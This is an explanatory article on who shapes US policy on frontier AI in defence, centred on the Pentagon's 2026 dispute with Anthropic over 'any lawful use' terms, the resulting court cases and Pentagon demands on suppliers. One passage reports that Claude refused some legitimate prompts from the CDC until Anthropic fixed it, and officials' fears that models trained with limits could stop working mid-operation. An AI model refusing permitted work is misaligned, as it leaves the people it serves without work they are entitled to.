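# Who shapes policy on frontier AI in defence, and what each side wants

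## What is the debate about, and who takes part?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on them, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The best-known model families are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Their makers sell them mainly to offices, programmers and the general public, but armed forces also use them for intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and targeting support. Military AI is a broader term for any AI system that armed forces develop or use, from logistics software to weapons. Much of it is narrower than a frontier model, such as a program that can only recognise vehicles in drone video.

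The debate is about the terms on which armed forces may use frontier AI. AI companies normally set usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their models. Some also set red lines, which are uses they say they will not permit under any contract. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) wants suppliers to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for any legal purpose. The disagreement is therefore about legal uses that someone outside the armed forces considers unsafe or wrong, and about who gets to rule them out. In early 2026, this dispute led the Pentagon to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which can exclude it from defence systems.

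### How a model reaches a military user

AI developers seldom supply their models directly to military users, because classified work runs on closed networks and few companies have the government accreditation to operate software on them. The arrangement that Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir announced in November 2024 is typical. Anthropic trained the model, Claude. Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud servers and the managed service through which customers call the model. Palantir, a data-analysis company with mostly government and defence customers, acted as integrator and offered Claude inside its platform, where analysts already worked with their data.

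SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies accredited for Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for networks holding information classified up to "secret". Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that the three companies' stated aims included faster document review and better-informed decisions in time-sensitive situations, with officials keeping their authority to decide.

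In May 2026 the War Department widened the chain by announcing agreements with eight companies, including cloud providers and the chipmaker NVIDIA as well as model developers, to deploy AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks "for lawful operational use". Many users use a model inside a platform they already have, such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. Unclassified office work goes through a separate portal, GenAI.mil, which began with Gemini. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is much clumsier than the civilian products. One official said that twenty minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic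 by October*).

These links separate the company that writes the usage policy from the person who types the request, so the company can prohibit a use but has little means of noticing a breach. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

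### Two dimensions of military use

Military uses of frontier AI differ in how close they come to lethal force. Office work is the furthest from it, as when staff use GenAI.mil to research a question or format a document. Intelligence analysis is closer, and Anthropic described Claude's work on classified networks as this kind of task, the rapid processing of large amounts of complex data. Support to a live operation is closer still. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes press reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Targeting is the closest of these uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombardment of Iran.

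The last step is the weapon itself. In July 2026 the manufacturer Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog, an autonomous weapon system, for defence against drones. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

The other dimension is how much the system decides without a person. At the low end, a model summarises a report and a person does everything else. In decision support, the AI analyses or recommends, for example by ranking possible targets, and a person decides. An agent takes many steps between human checks, such as searching several classified databases and drafting a recommendation from the results.

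Weapons also fall along this scale. A "fire and forget" missile homes in by itself on a target that a person picked. A defensive gun may shoot at incoming missiles unprompted while an operator watches and can stop it. At the top end, a drone finds and attacks a target after launch with nobody watching. A weapon is usually called fully autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack.

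A use can score high on one dimension and low on the other. The defensive gun operates with almost no human input but shoots down missiles, while targeting software formally leaves every decision to people, though its output may lead to deaths. The Pentagon disclosed in court filings in June 2026 that a government version of Grok ran inside Maven during the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a decision, but it does explain why critics doubt that human sign-off is enough. They want "meaningful human control", which requires that a person understand a use of force, be able to stop it and answer for it.

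### Where the rules come from

Most of the rules on frontier models are in contracts, largely because nobody has written them elsewhere. Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the matter in April 2026. Each contract is between two parties, and outsiders may never see it. The Intercept had to sue to obtain some 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI agreements, which were heavily redacted. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026.

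A ministry can also bind itself by directive. The main American example is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 policy. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get operator input before continuing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

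The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from that senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target, although press accounts often credit it with more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person may exercise the necessary judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then choose targets by itself. A commentary in War on the Rocks defends this approach, arguing that "loop" language implies a constant oversight that even conventional weapons lack. The Harvard Law School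 International Human Rights Clinic sees significant loopholes and points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the police or the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

The directive's exclusions matter more for frontier models than its rules do. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A chatbot that drafts a target list for an analyst is hard to call a weapon system, so the directive's tests and reviews probably do not apply to it. If similar software is part of a weapon but only points out targets to an operator, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review.

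The definitions leave room for argument too. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target, but one who tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not, which makes the weapon autonomous. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. The Congressional Research Service, summarising the same text, reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with no supervisor and puts supervised ones in a separate class. A contract that forbids "fully autonomous weapons" might or might not cover supervised weapons. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. The question is becoming more pressing, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026 and an internal memo has since set near-term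 deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Legislation could settle such questions, but Congress has so far mostly asked for information. Under successive annual defence acts, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and disclose any waiver. In the summer of 2026 a Senate panel went further and approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's vote is an early stage in making law. The president can act faster, and in June 2026 Donald Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, according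 to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

Courts take part only when somebody sues, and they rule on whether the government acted lawfully, a narrower question than whether a use of AI is wise. Their decisions still matter. In September 2026, for example, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

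International talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Given their subject, the talks are relevant to frontier models only at the far end of both dimensions. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations in favour of a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, American diplomats have based their position in the talks on the directive's phrase about "appropriate" human judgment.

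### The actors and their powers

| Actor | Chief priority | What it can do | Can it block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministries and armed forces | Dependable access to the best models | Buy, change supplier, issue directives, exclude a company | Yes |
| Presidents and governments | Military advantage over rivals | Order agencies to adopt or drop a system | Yes |
| AI developers | Revenue and influence, in some cases with red lines | Sell, refuse to sell, set usage policies, sue | For their own models |
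| Cloud providers and integrators | Keeping their place in defence systems | Host, connect or replace models | For their own services |
| Company employees | A say in what their work is for | Protest, resign | Only through their employer |
| Safety researchers | Evidence that systems are reliable | Test, publish, advise | No |
| Lawmakers | Oversight of the armed forces | Legislate, withhold money, demand reports | Yes, with a majority |
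| Courts | Legality | Suspend, annul or uphold government acts | Yes, if someone sues |
| Rights and humanitarian organisations | Protection of civilians and of privacy | Campaign, sue, speak at international talks | Only by winning in court |
| Other states | Their own security and the rules of war | Negotiate, sign or reject agreements | In talks that need consensus |
| The public | Safety, at home and in war | Vote, protest | Only through elections |

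A developer's power to block by refusing to sell is often weaker than it looks, because the buyer can look for another model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of classified work had already moved from Claude to competing models, Vincent reported. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake and wanted several suppliers. One developer's refusal has less effect as suppliers become more interchangeable, unless they all refuse the same thing.

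In talks that require consensus, any state can block an agreement, even one that most states support. This favours governments that are content with the present rules.

Researchers, campaigners and the public can comment on nearly everything, but they need a judge, an employer or a legislature to stop anything. Some discussions are also closed to them. For example, the working group that supports senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 admits only federal employees and active-duty service members.

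### From Project Maven to the July 2025 contracts

Google employees once changed their company's policy on military AI. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in April 2017 to bring AI into military work, beginning with the analysis of drone video. In 2018 Google staff protested and some resigned. That June the company said it would not renew the contract, and it adopted a ban on AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The Pentagon's plans remained largely intact, however. Microsoft announced its own sale of AI to the military in October, and Palantir now supplies a targeting platform that still carries the Maven name.

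OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its own ban in 2025, according to The Intercept. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows" for national security missions. OpenAI had been selected earlier that summer and the other three joined it later, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*. The awards were two-year prototype agreements, which The Decoder explained are outside standard federal procurement rules. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, but *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) listed intelligence analysis and logistics among the areas where the Pentagon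 had said it wanted AI.

The contract papers that The Intercept later obtained describe an arrangement closer to a partnership than a software sale. The companies were to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, join its officials in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

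Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, noticed that the agreements also listed "autonomous systems" as a field of work, and she doubted the red lines that some of the same companies later announced. The phrase alone does not prove her point, since it also covers unarmed drones. The original agreements paid for prototypes. When the Pentagon sought to extend the agreements to its classified networks, the two sides had to state what the limits were, or that there were none, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the wording.

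## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms?

The disagreement arose from a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and on "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, fully autonomous weapons). Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these events, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

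Neither restriction was new. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were already looser than those for commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but the two bans had been there throughout. The Pentagon's own security agency still cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. The bans were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

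### From the January memo to the removal order

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, making a demand from one negotiation general policy. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Six days earlier, US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, reportedly with some help from Claude. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of the model in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic filed in court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode made him wonder whether the company "would cause their software to stop working".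 Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection. The episode helps explain Michael's unease but is weak evidence that the company would sabotage an operation.

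The private talks stayed polite. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Both sides were sharper in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth rejecting AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

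Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no other vendor had ever raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

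Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to defence, such as accounting. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

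The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On 5 or 6 March (accounts of the two court rulings differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

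### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon was arguing about authority as much as software. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the country fights, and the law already limits what they may do. If a supplier adds its own limits, part of the decision passes to unelected people. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

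Michael had a concrete example to support this claim, which otherwise sounds overblown for two narrow exceptions. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with missiles on the way would have to phone a software supplier for permission.

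Michael also argued that the Pentagon could not trust a product it could not fully inspect. In his memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later stopped relying on that claim because Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into future versions, which it alone trains.

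The worry about refusals has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody had meant any harm, but a similar refusal in battle could lead to deaths. The government also argued that ending its own dealings with Anthropic would not be enough, because contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon.

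### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. Its objection to autonomous weapons was practical and, at least in principle, temporary. It said that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that the consequences of a mistake were too grave.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". An analyst might also collect more about Americans than intended. An "any lawful use" clause did not satisfy Anthropic, mainly because it gives no protection where the law has a gap.

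Anthropic denied wanting any control over operations. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier if it disliked the contract terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's technical witnesses said that a deployed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. Each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone may use it.

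Lin said no one disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier. The lawsuits were about whether refusing the clause made Anthropic a danger to national security, so that the government could also keep other companies from using Claude in defence work.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. A company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. On 9 March, Anthropic filed a petition there and took its other complaints to a trial court in San Francisco.

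| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | US Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit (Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao) |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
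| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban for all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims, 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September |

The difference in wording mattered because the phrase "any person" in the 2018 law is easier to apply to an American company that nobody suspects of working for an enemy. Congress wrote the older law because it feared attacks on military systems through the global electronics trade, and in 2012 the Pentagon described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, officials had rarely used the 2018 law and had passed over the ordinary ways of winding down a contract.

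### Judge Lin's rulings on retaliation

On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures before her while the case went on. Her order restored the position as it stood on 27 February but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then asked for a final decision on the written record. The hearing took place on 30 July, and Lin gave her judgment four weeks later.

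Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. Under the First Amendment, a company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

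Most of the evidence about the officials' motives came from the officials themselves. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote in his risk memo that Anthropic had begun to act in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He listed this among the reasons the risk had grown, which was an odd factor to include in an assessment of whether software was safe.

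The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and got into trouble only when it refused the clause. Lin answered that the two restrictions were also old, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. This part of her reasoning is not conclusive, because the Pentagon's demands had changed even though Anthropic's terms had not.

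Her point about the scale of the response is harder to answer. A buyer worried about a product can remove it without banning it from the Treasury or forbidding contractors from unrelated dealings with its maker. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on those dealings, yet he never withdrew it.

Courts give the government more leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin thought that a boycott reaching into private business went well beyond a customer's role, and that Anthropic would win even with the extra leeway. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

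Lin also ruled for Anthropic on the supply chain law. She held that Congress had aimed it at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who states its terms openly does not fit the definition. The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to committees. Regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

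The official reasons also shifted. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. The District Court found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by not letting it respond beforehand, when the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. Lin concluded that the stated grounds looked like a pretext, partly because officials who treated Anthropic as a saboteur kept negotiating with it and were soon discussing its newer Mythos model.

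Anthropic lost one constitutional claim, that Trump had no power to give his order to the agencies, largely because it cited too little law in support.

### The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 ruling

In the Washington case, the judges refused on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

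At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, focused on how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September, the two judges formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Katsas wrote the majority opinion.

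The majority read the 2018 law broadly. The law's definition of a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and in the majority's view Anthropic does this when it trains limits into Claude. Good intentions made no difference because, as Katsas wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

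Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot make do with systems "trapped in amber". It also considered what it called the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Reuters reported. Since the government had told Lin that real-time access was not its true concern, this fear presumably rests on limits Anthropic trains into the model beforehand.

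The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to milder alternatives that involved a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing because Anthropic had received the Pentagon's materials on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had still refused on 3 June to reconsider. Lin, however, had inferred from similar facts that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information at the outset.

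The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety but saw no causal link between the campaigning and the exclusion. It held that the Pentagon had acted because the company turned down a contract term that officials "deemed essential". All three judges had already said in their April order that the refusal prompted the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes extracts from that order.

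Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only acts meant to subvert and deceive, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that any company that replaces Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

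Henderson's objection is stronger because the government admitted to Lin, in the other case, that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Every developer trains limits into its models and retrains them for each version, so on the majority's reading almost any AI supplier could qualify as a risk. Anthropic differed from the others in declining the clause and publicly explaining why. The majority's best answer is that a declared refusal gives the buyer real evidence of how later versions may behave. But a company that wanted to tamper with its model would be unlikely to announce its objections first.

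The two rulings disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but they conflict less than the headlines suggest. Lin reviewed Trump's order and the boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act. The D.C. Circuit also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

### Who took sides, and what they feared

Fifteen supporting briefs in the D.C. Circuit backed Anthropic, and one, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, backed the government.

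Anthropic's supporters had little else in common. They included:

- Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, and separate groups of retired senior officers, former service secretaries and former national security officials
- 149 former judges
- civil-liberties and free-speech organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute
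- employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity
- technology trade associations, investors and a taxpayers' group
- Catholic theologians and a religious technology network

No rival AI developer filed a brief in its own name.

Industry worried first about its contracts. Trade associations told the California court that partners had frozen projects and that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude. They also worried that the government could do the same to them without "findings or process". The Industry Trade Associations (2026) that filed in Washington included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). After the ruling, CCIA criticised the wider meaning of "supply chain risk" and the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

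In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic similarly argued that the legal principles at stake affected every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

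Anthropic suffered some documented commercial damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed to the company's growth in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction was already in force by then.

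After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many contractors drop the products out of caution, they will bring about part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic again objected to the missing notice. It also warned that American firms could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense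 Supply Risk Ban* reported.

Two writers at Lawfare saw merit in Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a slim basis for a forecast. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

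The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now. Lin's judgment blocks the older designation, the ban across all agencies and the ban on contractors' private dealings. Both rulings may face years of appeals.

### What each side could force the other to do

The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the company never dropped its two exceptions. But the military still got AI on the terms it wanted from other suppliers. Anthropic's exceptions bound the Pentagon only while it chose to use Claude, and even then the company had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them.

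The courts could limit the wider punishment but could do almost nothing to make the Pentagon keep buying from Anthropic. Lin's judgment protects the company's business with civilian agencies and private companies, which is worth far more than its $200 million Pentagon agreement, but it could not restore its military work. The delay also helped the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit ruled about three weeks after the 180-day removal period had ended, and by early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, the BBC reported. A victory on rehearing would clear Anthropic's name and might let contractors use Claude again, but the Pentagon would still be free to buy elsewhere.

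Other disputes may go differently. The Pentagon was fighting a war and had come to depend on one model for its classified work. Its leaders also announced their anger on social media, which gave Lin evidence that few plaintiffs get. If a ministry quietly let a contract lapse, a court would have much less to examine. The government also identified no operation that Anthropic had interfered with, so it is hard to judge from this case how much the two exceptions would have hampered the military in practice.

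Anthropic refused and went public in the same statement, and the government acted the next day, so we also cannot know how the Pentagon would have treated a supplier that refused the same clause quietly. Lin thought the publicity brought on the punishment, while the D.C. majority thought the refusal did.

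## What do defence ministries and armed forces want from AI suppliers?

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth asked for the newest models within weeks, permission for any lawful use, and components that the military can replace. The White House later also asked for a guarantee that no company could disable a model that troops depend on. Anthropic turned down one of these demands, permission for any lawful use, when it kept its two exceptions. The demands partly conflict, and parts of the US government rank them differently.

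### Speed, and what it costs in testing

Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and he wants the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to meet that deadline is a "primary procurement criterion". He also started seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who reports every month and had six months to show users a first result. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

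The hurry comes mainly from worry about rivals. US experts think China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. If they are right, a military that takes a year to approve a model loses the whole lead. But the Pentagon integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to one official.

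Hegseth also put pressure on users. He wanted future funding to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and what it does for the mission, and he ordered a budget review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Some managers have responded by requiring staff to use it. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another official warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

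Hegseth wants to move faster, even if that means less testing. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend.) GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era."

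Testers have reason to worry, because Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half in May 2025. A general-purpose model is also harder to test than a radar, because users can ask it to do almost anything. Some testing specialists want more trials, including ones in which a team attacks the AI as an enemy would.

The White House has since become more cautious. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, calls for "rigorous" security and functionality measures and gives officials 120 days to propose standard test methods. It also repeats the demand for rapid access to the newest models, but does not explain whether testing or rapid access should take priority when a test takes longer than a month.

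### Freedom from a supplier's restrictions

Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon's impatience with usage policies is partly practical, which is easy to miss because the final argument was over only two exceptions. Senior officials told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Anthropic first gave them 25 pages of restrictions, and that months of talks reduced these to two exceptions. A planning staff that must check 25 pages before each new task will often decide not to use the model.

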